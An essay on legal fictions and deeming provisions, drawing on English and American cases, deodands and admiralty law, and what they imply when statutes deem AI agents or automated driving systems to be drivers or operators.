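# What breaks when rules written for human actors are deemed to apply to AI agents

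## Legal fictions, deeming provisions and what a rule takes for granted

A legal fiction is a statement that the law treats as true to reach a legal result, even though the people applying it know it is false or do not care whether it is true. In *Ancient Law* (1861), the legal historian Henry Maine described how a foreigner could sue in a Roman court by stating that he was a Roman citizen, a claim the defendant had no right to contest. Modern legislatures do something similar with deeming provisions, which are clauses in a statute or regulation that require people to treat one thing as another for some legal purpose. *The Truth And Nothing But The Truth?* (2010) gives the example of the French and Belgian civil codes, which class certain animals, seeds and tools as immovable property.

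Legislators, agencies and scholars sometimes use the same device for artificial intelligence. Most rules of conduct address people, such as drivers, officials, employers or thieves. When a machine takes over what such a person used to do, a quick way to keep the old rule in force is to treat the machine as if it were that person. Some rules still serve their purpose when applied this way, but others no longer do, even though their wording is unchanged.

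The problem is sharpest with AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and act towards a goal with little step-by-step human direction. A person sets the goal. The system then chooses an action, carries it out through software or machinery, and uses the result to choose the next one, and it may continue for a long time before anyone checks. Agents can write and run computer code, for example, or place orders with suppliers. An automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that together perform the whole task of driving on a sustained basis, works this way to drive a vehicle. These agents can act without having a bank account, a licence or anything to lose.

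### Fuller's definition and its neighbours

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller wrote the standard modern account of fictions in three essays of 1930 and 1931. He defined a fiction as either "a statement propounded with a complete or partial consciousness of its falsity" or "a false statement recognized as having utility". Soifer (1986), in *Reviewing Legal Fictions*, thought that no one had really improved on this definition. Its first half concerns the speaker's state of mind and its second half concerns usefulness, so a statement that began as an honest mistake can become a fiction once lawyers notice the mistake but keep the statement because it is useful. Petroski (2013), in *Legal fictions and the limits of legal language*, argues that the emphasis on conscious falsehood is incomplete, and that lawyers generally use the label "fiction" when they sense that further justification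 to outsiders would be futile.

Unlike a fiction, a presumption can usually be rebutted. A court that presumes a husband is the father of his wife's child will normally drop the presumption if someone proves otherwise. Scholars disagree about whether irrebuttable presumptions, which allow no contrary proof, belong with fictions. Luft (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, groups them with fictions. *The Truth And Nothing But The Truth?* keeps them separate because a court applying an irrebuttable presumption ignores the true facts, while a court using a fiction starts from the true facts and deliberately misdescribes them. A presumption can also become a fiction over time. Del Mar (2013), in *Recovering legal fictions*, discusses a presumption in American securities law, borrowed from economics, that defrauded investors had relied on the fraud. It became entrenched over fifteen years in which nobody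 managed to rebut it. If economists came to agree that the underlying theory was false and the courts kept the rule anyway, Del Mar would call the result a fiction.

An analogy is more limited than a legal fiction or deeming provision. A judge who reasons that an automated driving system (ADS) is like a driver because it steers and brakes can stop applying the rules for drivers where the likeness ends. A judge or legislature that declares the ADS to be the driver gives no such reason, and every rule containing the word "driver" may then apply to it.

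A legal fiction is not ordinarily a lie, because nobody expects the listener to believe it. Luft argues that such statements need not even be false when read in full. On this reading, "the foundation is a person" is short for "according to a fiction, the foundation is a person", and a second rule then gives legal capacity to anything that is a person, whether really or by fiction.

Legal fictions are hardest to distinguish from ordinary legal definitions. The philosopher Chaïm Perelman held that a legislature creates no fiction when it grants legal personality to an association, since the legislature has settled what the legal reality is. Luft, by contrast, treats deeming provisions as fictions in the full sense, and gives the example of a rule that deems a child born outside marriage to be unrelated to its father. For AI, the label matters little, because the mismatch between software and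 rules written for people remains either way. A clause under which "vehicle" includes a bicycle only settles what the word covers, but a clause that deems software to be a driver uses a word that keeps its ordinary meaning in many other rules, and the people who drafted those rules were thinking of someone with eyes and a driving licence.

### Goods worth less than forty shillings

English juries produced the best-known example. Under an Act from the twelfth year of Queen Anne's reign, anyone who stole goods worth forty shillings (two pounds) or more from a dwelling house lost "benefit of clergy", an old privilege that by then spared many first offenders from the gallows. The wording appears in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, for 29 March 1811, when Samuel Romilly asked the House of Commons to repeal this part of the Act.

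Juries had long got round it by convicting the thief but valuing the goods at less than forty shillings. In the same debate, Hansard reports, a Mr Abercromby told the House of a woman who had stolen a ten-pound note, with a face value of two hundred shillings, which the jury valued at under forty. Over ten years the courts had tried 895 people and acquitted 155. Juries found 414 of the other 740 guilty of stealing less than forty shillings' worth. Some of the 414 had no doubt taken goods worth that little, and Abercromby had no figures for how many, so the banknote is clearer evidence that juries deliberately undervalued what was stolen.

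Parliament had not amended the Act, but its effect had changed completely. The speakers of 1811 were complaining about juries, though retellings often credit the judges and focus on a valuation of 39 shillings, as *The Truth And Nothing But The Truth?* does. Juries reduced charges under other statutes too. According to London Lives' *The Criminal Trial*, juries at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, convicted 20 per cent of all defendants on a reduced charge between 1690 and 1800, against 4.5 per cent in the following century. Jurors were unwilling to send any but the worst offenders to their deaths, and conviction on a reduced charge meant whipping, branding or transportation instead.

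The fiction saved lives but also did harm, though the reformers may have overstated it. Abercromby produced returns showing that, from 1802 to 1806, the authorities committed 669 people for trial but the courts tried only 379. He attributed the gap to victims who would not prosecute when the penalty was death, which is probably part of the explanation. But grand juries, which screened cases before trial, threw out a substantial minority of all charges, according to London Lives, so they account for some of the 290 missing trials.

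There is better evidence that the practice was unpredictable. By January 1829 the threshold for the death penalty was five pounds, and juries were still undervaluing stolen goods to keep defendants below it. The Spectator reported that month on Frederick Byrne, who had taken a gold watch worth eight pounds but was convicted of stealing less than five pounds' worth. He faced a second charge over a watch valued at ten pounds. His counsel asked for the same leniency, but the jury refused and the court sentenced him to hang.

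Parliament could have solved the problem more plainly at any time by changing the law. In 1811 one opponent of repeal offered to raise the threshold from forty shillings to forty pounds, so that juries would no longer have cause "to shut their eyes to facts". The Commons passed Romilly's bills that year, but the Lords rejected them.

### What fictions are good and bad for

Jeremy Bentham, the philosopher and law reformer, wrote that in English law fiction is "a syphilis, which runs in every vein". *The Conceits of Our Legal Imagination* (Boyte, 2014) sets out his constitutional argument that judges who pretend to apply an old rule while making a new one are taking power that belongs to the legislature, and doing it where the public cannot see. Bentham also believed that anyone was unlikely to invent a new fiction again, but *Surviving Fictions* points out that the English courts did so twenty-five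 years after his death. His objection that judges take legislative power has little force against a deeming provision, because the legislature itself creates the fiction, but his objection to concealment still applies.

Maine thought Bentham had missed the historical importance of legal fictions. Maine used "fiction" broadly, for any assumption that hides a change in how a rule operates while its wording stays the same. He considered fictions invaluable in early societies, where people want improvement but fear change. He doubted that society would have got beyond the family group without the fiction of adoption, which creates a family tie between people not related by blood. But he rejected fictions in mature legal systems. "They have had their day", he wrote. When an old rule stays in the books while a different one operates in practice, he argued, lawyers can no longer tell where either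 belongs.

Fuller was the most tolerant. He saw fictions as scaffolding that lawyers can use while they work out how to say something new, and remove afterwards. But he doubted that a judge who could state the new rule plainly would ever do better with a fiction. Del Mar disagrees. He argues that a court commits itself to less by using a fiction than by stating a new rule, and that later courts can see how the result works before they either state it openly as a rule or quietly drop it.

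Fuller tolerated fictions but warned that a fiction is safe only while its users remember that it is false. Once people believe it, it "becomes dangerous and loses its utility". Boyte remarks that Fuller did not elaborate, but the ten-pound note illustrates the danger. Valuing the note at 39 shillings to spare a thief misled nobody, because everyone in court knew what it was worth. If a later court had taken the verdict at face value, however, and ordered the thief to repay the victim only 39 shillings, the fiction would have decided a question it was not made to settle. Soifer observes that fictions "do not hold still" in this way. His example is the corporation, which American courts first called a person for certain constitutional purposes and then for many more. Similarly, someone who forgets that "the ADS is the driver" is a pretence will assume that the ADS can do whatever drivers do,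 instead of checking each rule about drivers before relying on it.

### Deeming the actor and deeming the act

It is easy to confuse deeming an AI to be the actor with deeming its act to be the act of a person or company. Under the first fiction, an automated driving system (ADS) is "the driver" and has a driver's duties. Under the second, if the ADS runs a red light, the manufacturer is held responsible as though it had run the light itself. Lawyers call the second fiction attribution, which means treating one entity's act or state of mind as another's. The law routinely attributes an employee's act to the employer in this way.

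Copyright law has long used attribution. When an American employee writes something as part of the job, the employer "is considered the author" under the Copyright Act. The employer is legally the author from the beginning, not someone who acquires the employee's rights. Boyte accepts that this may be expedient but objects that it hides the real creator, so lawyers stop asking what authorship is. Similarly, attributing an AI's acts to someone else gives the court a defendant who can pay, but it can draw attention away from what happened inside the machine.

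When a law deems an AI to be the actor, the question is whether the AI has the abilities the rule depends on. Attribution leaves the duty with a person or company, and the question is then how far it makes sense to treat a company as having seen, known or chosen something that only its software registered. A legislature can use both fictions at once, by treating an automated driving system (ADS) as the driver under the rules of the road and making its owner pay the tickets. Neither fiction has to make the AI a legal person, an entity that can hold both rights and duties.

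### The parts of a rule

Under a simple traffic rule, a driver who faces a red light must stop before the line. The conduct the rule requires is stopping. Its presupposed capacity is what the drafters assumed whoever must obey it could do, which here is to see the light, know what red means and work the brakes. Its purpose, as distinct from its wording, is to prevent collisions between crossing streams of traffic. Someone must also be able to check compliance, either with a roadside camera or by waving the car down and talking to the driver. The sanction for breaking the rule is a fine, penalty points or, eventually, the loss of the licence.

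| Part of the rule | Human driver | The law deems the ADS to be the driver | The law deems the driving to be the company's act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Stops before the line | The vehicle can stop | The company must build and run a vehicle that stops |
| Presupposed capacity | Sight, knowledge of the signal, control of the brakes | Sensors and software stand in, as well as their design allows | The company sees nothing at the junction and depends on the ADS |
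| Purpose | No collisions | Met whenever the vehicle stops in time | Met whenever the vehicle stops in time |
| Check | Camera, or a conversation at the roadside | The camera still works; the officer has nobody to question | The number plate leads to the company, which may hold driving records |
| Sanction | Fine, points, loss of licence | The ADS has no money and no fear of losing a licence | A fine is a business cost; points need a company permit to attach to |

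When the ADS is the driver, the rule's assumptions about conduct and purpose still hold, but its sanction fails completely. Capacity is harder to deal with because it can fail only some of the time. Sensors that read a signal correctly on a dull afternoon may misread it against a low sun. A human may too, but not necessarily in the same conditions, and the wording of the rule does not show this difference.

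How much a disabled part of a rule matters depends on how much compliance relied on it. The lack of a fine matters little if engineers have built the vehicle to stop at every red light, but it is most of the problem if the company discovers that a more aggressive setting saves two minutes a trip.

The parts also depend on one another. Romilly made this argument when he tried again in 1813, this time against the statute that made it a capital crime to steal five shillings' worth of goods privately from a shop. According to Hansard, he told the Commons that over five years in London and Middlesex, the courts had convicted 18 of the 188 people committed for the offence, and none had been hanged. He asked what terror a law could carry when everyone knew that nobody enforced it. On his account, mercy at the checking stage had ruined the sanction, which therefore no longer served the law's purpose.

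William Garrow, the Solicitor General, thought the same practice showed that the system was working. He conceded that literal enforcement would turn the criminal courts into "shambles" (slaughterhouses), but he wanted to keep the death penalty in reserve for organised gangs, with judges free to spare everyone else. The two men agreed on how the capital statutes operated but not on their purpose. Anyone judging whether a rule still works under a pretence must first state the rule's purpose, which others may dispute.

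When a legal fiction disables part of a rule, legislators can repair that part if they notice the problem. The French and Belgian codes let one person enjoy another's property on condition of preserving it, a right called usufruct. They extend that right to money, grain and liquor, which nobody can use without using them up. Treating these goods as if they could be preserved would have removed the owner's protection, so Article 587 also requires the user to replace what is gone, at the end of the usufruct, with goods of the same quantity, quality and value. A statute that deems an automated driving system to be the driver can add similar clauses specifying who pays the fine and who must answer the officer's questions.

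## How far a legal pretence reaches

Legislators cannot adjust every rule that a deeming provision affects. When a statute requires judges to treat X as Y, they must decide which consequences of being Y also apply to X wherever legislators have not done so.

### A diver with an imaginary business

The leading British case is the UK Supreme Court's *Fowler v Commissioners for Her Majesty's Revenue and Customs* (2020). Martin Fowler, a diver who lived in South Africa, worked in the waters of the UK continental shelf in the tax years 2011/12 and 2012/13. The two countries have a treaty to avoid taxing the same income twice. Under article 14, an employee may owe tax where he does the work, which for Fowler meant Britain. Under article 7, a self-employed person with no permanent base in the other country owes tax only where he lives. The judges assumed for the appeal that Fowler was an employee,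 so Britain could apparently tax him.

The difficulty was a deeming provision, section 15 of the Income Tax (Trading and Other Income) Act 2005. When an employed diver helps to explore or exploit the seabed in British waters, it requires the tax authority, HMRC, to treat his duties "for income tax purposes as the carrying on of a trade". Article 3(2) of the treaty gave its undefined terms the meaning they had in the tax law of the country applying it. Fowler argued that if British tax law treated him as running a business, the treaty had to do the same, and only South Africa could tax him. He might then have paid tax in neither country, since South Africa would probably have treated him as an employee. The judges gave this possibility no weight because nobody had investigated South African law.

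The law firm HSF Kramer describes the case's four hearings. The first tribunal agreed with Fowler, the second agreed with HMRC, and the Court of Appeal sided with Fowler by a majority. Lord Justice Henderson, who was in the majority, saw "no room for doubt". He reasoned that a trade was the only source of the diver's income in the imaginary world that section 15 required the court to enter.

All five Supreme Court judges decided for HMRC. Lord Briggs, who wrote the judgment, asked why Parliament had created the fiction. Divers of this kind commonly paid their own costs, and self-employed people could deduct expenses more generously than employees could. Parliament therefore gave the divers the self-employed regime in 1978, and section 15 continued it. The fiction changed how Britain taxed a diver's earnings, not whether it could tax them or which of two countries should. Section 15 also used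 "employment" and "trade" in their ordinary senses, so there was no special meaning for article 3(2) to bring into the treaty.

### Inevitable corollaries and absurd results

Lord Briggs drew five points of guidance from earlier cases:

1. How far a fiction extends depends mainly on the wording of the statute that creates it.
2. A court should find out, if it can, for what purposes and between which people Parliament created the fiction. It should apply the fiction that far, but not where the effects would clearly fall outside those purposes.
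3. The purposes may be hard to find, and Parliament may not find it easy to mark the limits precisely.
4. A court should not apply a fiction so far that it produces unjust, absurd or anomalous results, unless clear language compels it to.
5. A court should still accept the consequences that would inevitably follow if the fiction were real.

The fifth point rests on a remark by Lord Asquith in *East End Dwelling Co Ltd v Finsbury Borough Council* (1952). A statute required the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, to imagine that a block of flats had been rebuilt, and the judges had to decide whether rent control would have applied to it. Lord Asquith thought that the imagined flats, being new, would not have been held to the 1939 level of rents. He said that when a statute requires you to imagine a state of affairs, you must not "cause or permit your imagination to boggle" at its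 "inevitable corollaries".

The fourth and fifth points are in tension. Henderson applied Lord Asquith's argument to tax. He reasoned that a man who really ran a diving business would have business profits, which fall under article 7. Lord Briggs called the same result anomalous. He conceded that the earlier judges' remarks "may fairly be said to point in different directions", and chose between them by looking at the purpose of section 15.

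The UK Supreme Court reached the opposite result three years later in *Commissioners for His Majesty's Revenue and Customs v Vermilion Holdings Ltd* (2023). Marcus Noble, a corporate adviser, had a stake in a share option that Vermilion had granted his firm in 2006 for outside work. The business then nearly failed. As part of a rescue in 2007, Noble became executive chairman and his firm accepted a smaller option in place of the old one. He later took over the new option and gained £636,238 from it. Under a deeming provision, an option that an employer makes available to an employee counts as available "by reason of" the employment, with an exception for family and personal gifts. HMRC therefore taxed the gain as employment income.

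The first tribunal found that the new option was really granted because of the old one, and declined to apply a fiction that contradicted this finding. A majority of the Scottish appeal judges agreed, and one of them called HMRC's result "anomalous, absurd and unjust". The UK Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Parliament had created the fiction so that nobody would have to investigate why an employer granted an option. A judge who investigates anyway and then sets the fiction aside as untrue "robs the deeming provision of its substance".

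The two decisions are consistent. Every legal fiction produces results at odds with the facts, so that alone cannot make a result absurd. In practice, the judges called a result anomalous when it clashed with the purpose of the fiction. They found such a clash in Fowler's exemption from British tax but not in Noble's tax bill.

Much therefore depends on finding the purpose, which HSF Kramer warns may be difficult. In *Fowler* the best evidence was an opinion that a government office published in 2011. The tribunal preferred it to a minister's statement to the Commons in 1978, when Parliament first passed the rule. Even a clear purpose can produce a very broad rule. One Essex Court's *HMRC v Vermilion Holdings Ltd*, a note from the chambers of the barrister who represented HMRC, welcomes the result but observes that a large bank might now trigger the tax by granting an option to someone without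 knowing that the person works for it.

### An invitation that had to arrive first

Judges have also created fictions themselves, which leaves later courts no statute whose purpose they can consult. American judges created one for children injured on other people's land. A landowner had to take care for the safety of invited guests but owed trespassers almost nothing. That rule assumes visitors can understand and respect boundaries, and small children often cannot. In 1873 the US Supreme Court allowed a claim by a boy injured on a railway turntable, a rotating platform for turning locomotives. Courts later explained such cases by pretending that a dangerous but tempting object "invites" the child onto the land, so that the child is not a trespasser. Fuller used this doctrine, called attractive nuisance, as an example of a plainly fictitious one.

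In *United Zinc & Chemical Company v. Britt et al* (1922), the US Supreme Court did not apply the fiction to two boys who died on a company's land. The company had demolished an acid and zinc works outside Iola, Kansas, in 1910 but left the cellar open, and water collected in it. The water looked clear, but the company knew it contained sulphuric acid and zinc sulphate. In July 1916 the brothers, aged eight and eleven, whose family was camping some distance away, came onto the land, went into the water and died. A jury found for the parents, and the first appeal court upheld the verdict.

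Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for the majority, reversed it. He accepted that a landowner who exposes young children to something certain to attract them might be treated as having invited them, since they "follow a bait as mechanically as a fish". But "temptation is not invitation", and an invitation has to reach the guest before he sets out. Holmes thought it doubtful that the boys could have seen the pool from anywhere they had a right to be, and he found no evidence that it had drawn them onto the land, so the company owed them no duty. The parents also pointed to the roads across the site, but Holmes replied that a road does not invite anyone to leave it except at its end.

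What the boys could see from outside has some bearing on how likely children were to come, but not on how poisonous the water was, what a fence would have cost, or whether an eight-year-old could detect acid. Holmes made the case depend on a detail that matters for real invitations, although the doctrine existed to protect children whom nobody had really invited.

His literal reading was deliberate, and it let him narrow a doctrine he distrusted without rejecting it. He wrote openly of cases where temptation "takes the place of invitation", and he worried about placing an "unjust and impracticable requirement" on landowners. He also noted that children were not in the habit of visiting the pool, which would have weakened the parents' case under almost any test. Justice Clarke and two colleagues dissented. They pointed out that the pool had brick sides and looked like a swimming pool, that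 the land had been unfenced for many years, and that a town of about 10,000 people lay next to it. They thought a jury was entitled to decide whether the company should have expected children. The US Supreme Court later relied on the decision to rule against an eight-year-old boy who had climbed a bridge in New York and touched a live wire, because it found he had neither permission nor invitation to be there.

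The replacement for the fiction asks directly about risk. In 1934 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, practitioners and academics, published a rule for trespassing children in its *Restatement of Torts*, a summary of American common law. In its later, revised form the rule makes a landowner liable if all of the following are true:

- The owner knows, or has reason to know, that children are likely to trespass at that spot.
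- The owner knows or has reason to know of the hazard, and should realise that it carries an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring them.
- The children are too young to discover the hazard or understand the danger.
- Keeping the hazard is of little use, and removing the danger costs little, compared with the risk.
- The owner fails to take reasonable care to protect the children.

The difference decided the appeal in *Taylor v. Alaska Rivers Navigation Co* (1964). A heavy cargo pallet had apparently fallen on a five-year-old who walked up a plank onto a moored barge. The trial judge dismissed the claim because nothing about the barge or pallet was peculiarly attractive or inherently dangerous. The Supreme Court of Alaska sent the case back. It treated attraction only as evidence of whether children were likely to come, and the fact that the village let its children out of school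 to watch the barges arrive was better evidence.

Ohio, which had rejected the turntable doctrine in 1907, waited until *Bennett v. Stanley* (2001) to adopt the Restatement rule. A five-year-old boy and his mother had drowned in a neighbour's disused swimming pool, which had filled with rainwater and frogs. The lower courts rejected the claim because neither had been invited onto the land. The Supreme Court of Ohio remarked that the Restatement had "removed legal fictions" and sent the case back so that a jury could consider whether the owners should have foreseen a child at the pool.

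### A promise that would have been void

English judges had meanwhile run into trouble by imagining a promise to repay. Someone who receives money by mistake should in fairness return it, even if he promised nothing. Judges came to explain the action for recovering such money, called "money had and received", by saying that the recipient had impliedly promised to repay it. This did no harm as long as a real promise to repay would have been valid.

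In *Sinclair v Brougham* (1914), decided by the House of Lords, even a real promise to repay would not have been binding. The Birkbeck Permanent Benefit Building Society existed to help its members buy houses, but it also took deposits from the public and grew into a large bank. When it collapsed in 1911, the courts held that it had no legal power to run a bank, so the deposit contracts were void. The remaining assets were enough to pay the ordinary creditors and the shareholders, but not the depositors as well.

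The depositors said that the society had their money and should return it, whether or not there was a valid contract. Their counsel argued that the society had lacked the power to borrow but had done nothing immoral, and that the old action rested on fairness. He added that if his clients had no claim, every repayment to a depositor in the previous fifty years had been improper, and the society could demand all of that money back.

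The Lords rejected this part of the case. Lord Sumner held that the action rested on "a notional or imputed promise to repay", and that a court could not impute a promise it would have struck down if someone had actually made it. Lord Dunedin calculated that this would leave the shareholders richer by "some 500 per cent", and called that appalling. The Lords avoided that result by letting depositors and shareholders follow their money into the remaining assets and share those assets in proportion to the amounts the society's books showed for each.

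Lord Sumner's reasoning had a serious policy behind it. If a society that may not borrow must always repay its lenders, the limit on its borrowing may mean little. But it is open to argument whether an order to return the money enforces the forbidden loan, and the imaginary promise made the answer look automatic. The reasoning still had force thirty years later. According to the All England Law Reports' note on *Transvaal & Delagoa Bay Investment Co Ltd v Atkinson and Wife* (1944), a claimant had to show both an unjust gain and circumstances in which the law would imply a contract to repay.

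A similar mistake led to the House of Lords' decision in *Westdeutsche Landesbank Girozentrale v. Islington London Borough Council* (1996). A German bank had paid a London council £2.5 million under a financial contract that the courts later decided councils had no power to make. The council had paid back about £1.35 million before it stopped. By the time the case reached the Lords, the council accepted that it owed the balance and disputed only the interest.

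Lord Browne-Wilkinson nonetheless urged his colleagues to reject the implied contract "unequivocally and finally". He wrote that the law imposes the duty to repay directly and does not need "an entirely fictitious agreement". The duty arises from unjust enrichment, meaning that the recipient has gained at the claimant's expense and has no good basis for keeping the money. On this approach, the Birkbeck depositors would have had an ordinary debt claim, because they had paid for a promise that turned out to be worthless. They would have ranked ahead of the shareholders instead of sharing with them.

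*Westdeutsche decided at last* (Evans, 1996), written the day after the judgment, records that the three judges in the majority would overrule the 1914 decision and the two dissenters would not. The disagreement was narrower than this split suggests. Lord Goff, one of the dissenters, thought the old case irrelevant and wanted to leave it standing as authority that such lenders must have some remedy, but he too described implied contract as the language of an earlier time. He was also inclined to think that returning the money would not enforce the void loan, because the claim would not depend on any of the loan's terms.

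### An illustration: the agent as operator

The same questions would arise if a legislature deemed software to be a person to whom existing rules apply. Some US states have done this by making the automated driving system the "operator" of a vehicle. The statute in this illustration is invented, and the answers are estimates of what a British court would do.

An Act on dockside cranes places its safety duties on "the operator". Parliament adds a clause saying that "an AI agent is deemed to be the operator" of any crane it controls. Ministers say they want cranes to run with nobody in the cab, under the same safety standards as before.

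| Possible corollary | Likely answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A crane with an empty cab is not running "without an operator" | Accept | Parliament passed the clause to allow this |
| The weight limits apply, and so does the duty to stop when someone walks under the load | Accept | Ministers wanted the same safety standards |
| The agent can claim rest breaks and a pension under employment law | Refuse | Those rights come from other statutes with other purposes |
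| The agent can own property and bring lawsuits, as human operators can | Refuse | Running a crane safely requires neither |
| The owner escapes all liability because "the operator" was at fault | Probably refuse | A clause about staffing cranes would leave injured people with nobody to sue |
| The agent must pass the operator's eyesight test | Unclear | The test protects people, but software cannot take it |
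| A supervisor who chose the lifting route is no longer an operator | Unclear | Ministers did not say whether the agent replaces human operators or joins them |
| An insurance policy for "the operator's negligence" covers the agent's errors | Unclear | The owner and the insurer chose those words, not Parliament |

The fourth and fifth points of Lord Briggs's guidance conflict over the eyesight test. An operator must pass the test, so by Lord Asquith's reasoning the agent must as well, and no crane could run without a person, which would defeat the clause. But if the judge drops the test, nobody has checked whether the agent can detect a worker on the quay. A judge might instead require an equivalent test of the cameras, but the Act contains no such test, so the judge would be writing one. A US regulator had to consider a similar gap when it was asked to read "driver" in vehicle-safety standards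 as covering software.

Whether the supervisor can also count as an operator depends largely on the clause's purpose. If Parliament wanted to end arguments about who was operating a crane, a court following *Vermilion* would refuse to hear evidence that she was really in charge. If it wanted only to permit empty cabs, that purpose would not release her from her own duties, and she and the agent might both be operators.

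Like Fowler's treaty, the insurance policy is a separate agreement that uses the same word. The insurer could say that it priced the risk of human mistakes. Even if the policy gave "operator" its meaning under the Act, the owner might still lose, as Fowler did despite a similar provision in article 3(2). The owner's best reply would be that section 15 did not change the meaning of "employment", whereas this clause changes who counts as an operator.

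A judge could also repeat the mistake of 1914. Suppose the Act requires the operator to sign a daily log of lifts. If the agent is the operator, its entry counts as the signature. But a judge might hold that software has no legal capacity to sign, so every log is void and every lift unlawful. The log is meant to let an inspector find out what the crane lifted and when, and a reliable electronic record would do that.

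## Things treated as wrongdoers: deodands, ships and forfeited property

Courts treated stones, carts, ships and cars as offenders long before anyone proposed treating software as a driver or an operator. None of these things could understand a rule or fear a penalty, but whether that mattered depended on what the court was trying to achieve.

### The court for stones and axes

Ancient Athens had several homicide courts, and one of them, at the Prytaneion, tried objects. The orator Demosthenes describes the procedure in his speech *Against Aristocrates* (available in translation from the Perseus Digital Library). If a stone or a piece of wood or iron struck a man, and nobody knew who had thrown it, someone who had the object could prosecute it. He argued that if even a lifeless thing had a right to a trial, it was outrageous for a decree to hand a human suspect over to his accusers without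 one.

Mixon (2026), a California court attorney, argues in *No box for robot*, a column about driverless cars, that the Athenians cast the stone beyond their borders to rid the city of the pollution caused by the death, not because they believed the stone had a guilty mind. If that is right, the trial served its purpose without requiring the stone to do anything it could not do.

The travel writer Pausanias gives the court a slightly different origin in Perseids' *Description of Greece*. A man killed an ox at an altar, left the axe there and fled the country. The Athenians tried the axe and acquitted it, and they repeated the trial every year. In this story everyone knew who had killed the ox, but the axe stood trial because he had gone, and ships later became defendants for a similar reason.

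### The deodand

In English law an object or animal that caused a death was a deodand, from the Latin for "to be given to God". An inquest jury identified the deodand and valued it. The Crown, or a local lord who held the right from the Crown, then took it or its value in money.

Lord Campbell, who led the campaign to abolish deodands, explained the rule to the House of Lords in February 1845. According to Hansard, he said the money had originally paid for masses for the soul of the dead person, who had died unprepared. The rule was not meant to punish the owner. Campbell would lose his sword even if a stranger took it without permission and killed someone with it.

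England stopped paying for such masses when it became Protestant, but it kept the forfeiture and a set of distinctions that now seemed arbitrary. If a man fell to his death while climbing the wheel of a stationary waggon, the owner forfeited only the wheel. If the waggon was moving, the owner forfeited the waggon, the horses and the load. A ship became a deodand if someone fell from it and died in fresh water, but not in salt water.

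Juries had never followed such rules closely. Kirton-Darling, in *Searching for pigeons in the belfry*, describes a workman who climbed up a church in 1272, went into the belfry after two pigeons and fell through an opening. The jury blamed the ladder he had used to get up, which it valued at sixpence. When a drunken sailor fell from a mast, another jury blamed a rope worth ten shillings rather than the ship. Jurors could decide how much the owner would pay by choosing which object to blame.

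Officials could exploit the same freedom. Legal History Miscellany's *Carts, Ships, and Trains* (2020) describes a man who lost his way in the dark and drowned in a river. A bishop's officials falsely declared that the money he was carrying had caused his death, so that the bishop could claim it.

### Juries against the railways

The deodand became important again when railways began killing people in large numbers. A passenger injured through a company's negligence could sue, but under *Baker v Bolton* (1808) relatives had no claim for the loss that a wrongful death caused them. In a debate recorded in Hansard, Campbell told the Lord Chancellor that a railway company would be very sorry to break his leg but would not care "one farthing" if it killed him.

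Coroners' juries could at least declare the engine a deodand. A legal magazine that Kirton-Darling quotes reported awards climbing to £500, £800 and then £2,000 in 1840. By then, jurors were using the deodand to punish negligence. Campbell complained that they reversed the law by imposing a deodand when the owner had been grossly negligent and none when the owner had been careful. Gross negligence that caused a death was manslaughter, so the jury should have accused the negligent person.

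A jury that recorded its real reason therefore gave the judges grounds to cancel the award. Campbell said that the Court of Queen's Bench had quashed almost all such awards for ten years. Thomas Wakley, a coroner and member of Parliament, described one case to the Commons in July 1846, according to Hansard. The London and Birmingham Railway had kept employing a man after "very gross offences", and his carelessness contributed to an accident. The jury imposed a deodand of £2,000. Wakley expected a challenge, so he had the Attorney General revise the document and a leading barrister check it, but the judges still threw it out.

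Families of the dead could not count on receiving the deodand, even when a jury set a large one. On Christmas Eve 1841 a Great Western train ran into a landslide at Sonning, and its heavy goods waggons crushed the third-class coaches, which the company had placed near the engine. Nine people died. Kirton-Darling reports that the jury blamed the company for this arrangement and imposed a deodand of £1,000. *The Times* announced that friends of the dead would receive £100 each, but the local lord of the manor replied that it was doubtful whether the deodand belonged to him. The company's accounts show no payment to him, though the company did pay hospital bills for the injured.

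### A claim against the company

The deodand had thus come to give transport companies a reason to be careful and, sometimes, to support bereaved families. It was poorly designed for both purposes, partly because the amount depended on the value of the object. In 1825 the widow of a London hairdresser received £50, the value of the coach and horses that had run him over. The widow of a labourer who fell down a hole while carrying a cask of ginger received £10, the value of the cask. In the final Commons debate, recorded in Hansard's *House Of Commons*, the Attorney General said that compensation depended on the value of the instrument and not on the extent of the injury.

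Abolishing the deodand without replacing it would have left families with even less. Lord Denman, the Lord Chief Justice, had struck down an £800 deodand in 1842, but he told the House of Lords that deodands were the only existing security against deaths from reckless conduct, and that this was a strong argument for a second bill giving families a claim. Campbell would not support abolition without that second bill.

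Parliament passed both measures in August 1846. The first, which Western Australian Legislation's *Deodands abolition (1846) (Imp)* reproduces, ended the forfeiture from 1 September. The second, the UK Parliament's *Fatal Accidents Act 1846*, made a wrongdoer liable in damages for causing a death. The Lord Advocate explained to the Commons that the bill created no new ground of liability. Anyone who would have had to compensate an injured person now had to compensate the family if that person died. Employers were already liable for injuries their servants negligently caused, so a railway company could now be liable for deaths too.

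This was a better way to pursue both purposes. The family received the money directly, in an amount that depended on its loss, and the court had to examine how the company had behaved. According to Hansard, Campbell predicted that juries would teach a lesson to companies that economised on rolling stock or hired incompetent staff. One Act removed a danger to the companies, while the other created one. Historians cited by Kirton-Darling describe railway interests lobbying for abolition, but Campbell had heard that railway influence in the Commons would be used against his bills. He said, according to Hansard, that one company alone could muster eighty votes.

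The new claim was much less useful to the poor than its supporters had hoped. One member, Wortley, had defended the deodand as "cheap and ready" relief and feared that families would be left suing a servant with no money. Kirton-Darling thinks events largely proved him right. Lawsuits were slow and expensive, and courts insisted on proof of financial loss and treated workers as having accepted the dangers of their jobs. Railway passengers' families did bring more claims, but for a miner's widow, a sympathetic jury in the local public house might well have been worth more than a right she could not afford to use.

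### Suing the ship

Admiralty law allows a claimant to sue a ship. Lawyers call this an action *in rem* (against a thing), as opposed to an action *in personam* (against a person). The court arrests the ship while it is in port. If nobody defends the claim, the court can sell the ship and pay the claimant from the proceeds.

Treating the ship as the defendant is practical because a foreign owner is usually out of reach and the ship will soon leave, as a report of a case in the Supreme Court of India (1992) points out. English admiralty judges and lawyers also did it to protect their court's business, according to a passage by Lord Steyn quoted in *Liability In Rem without Liability In Personam* (Cremean, 2024). For centuries the ordinary courts issued orders that stopped the Admiralty court from hearing claims against people, but the orders did not cover claims against ships.

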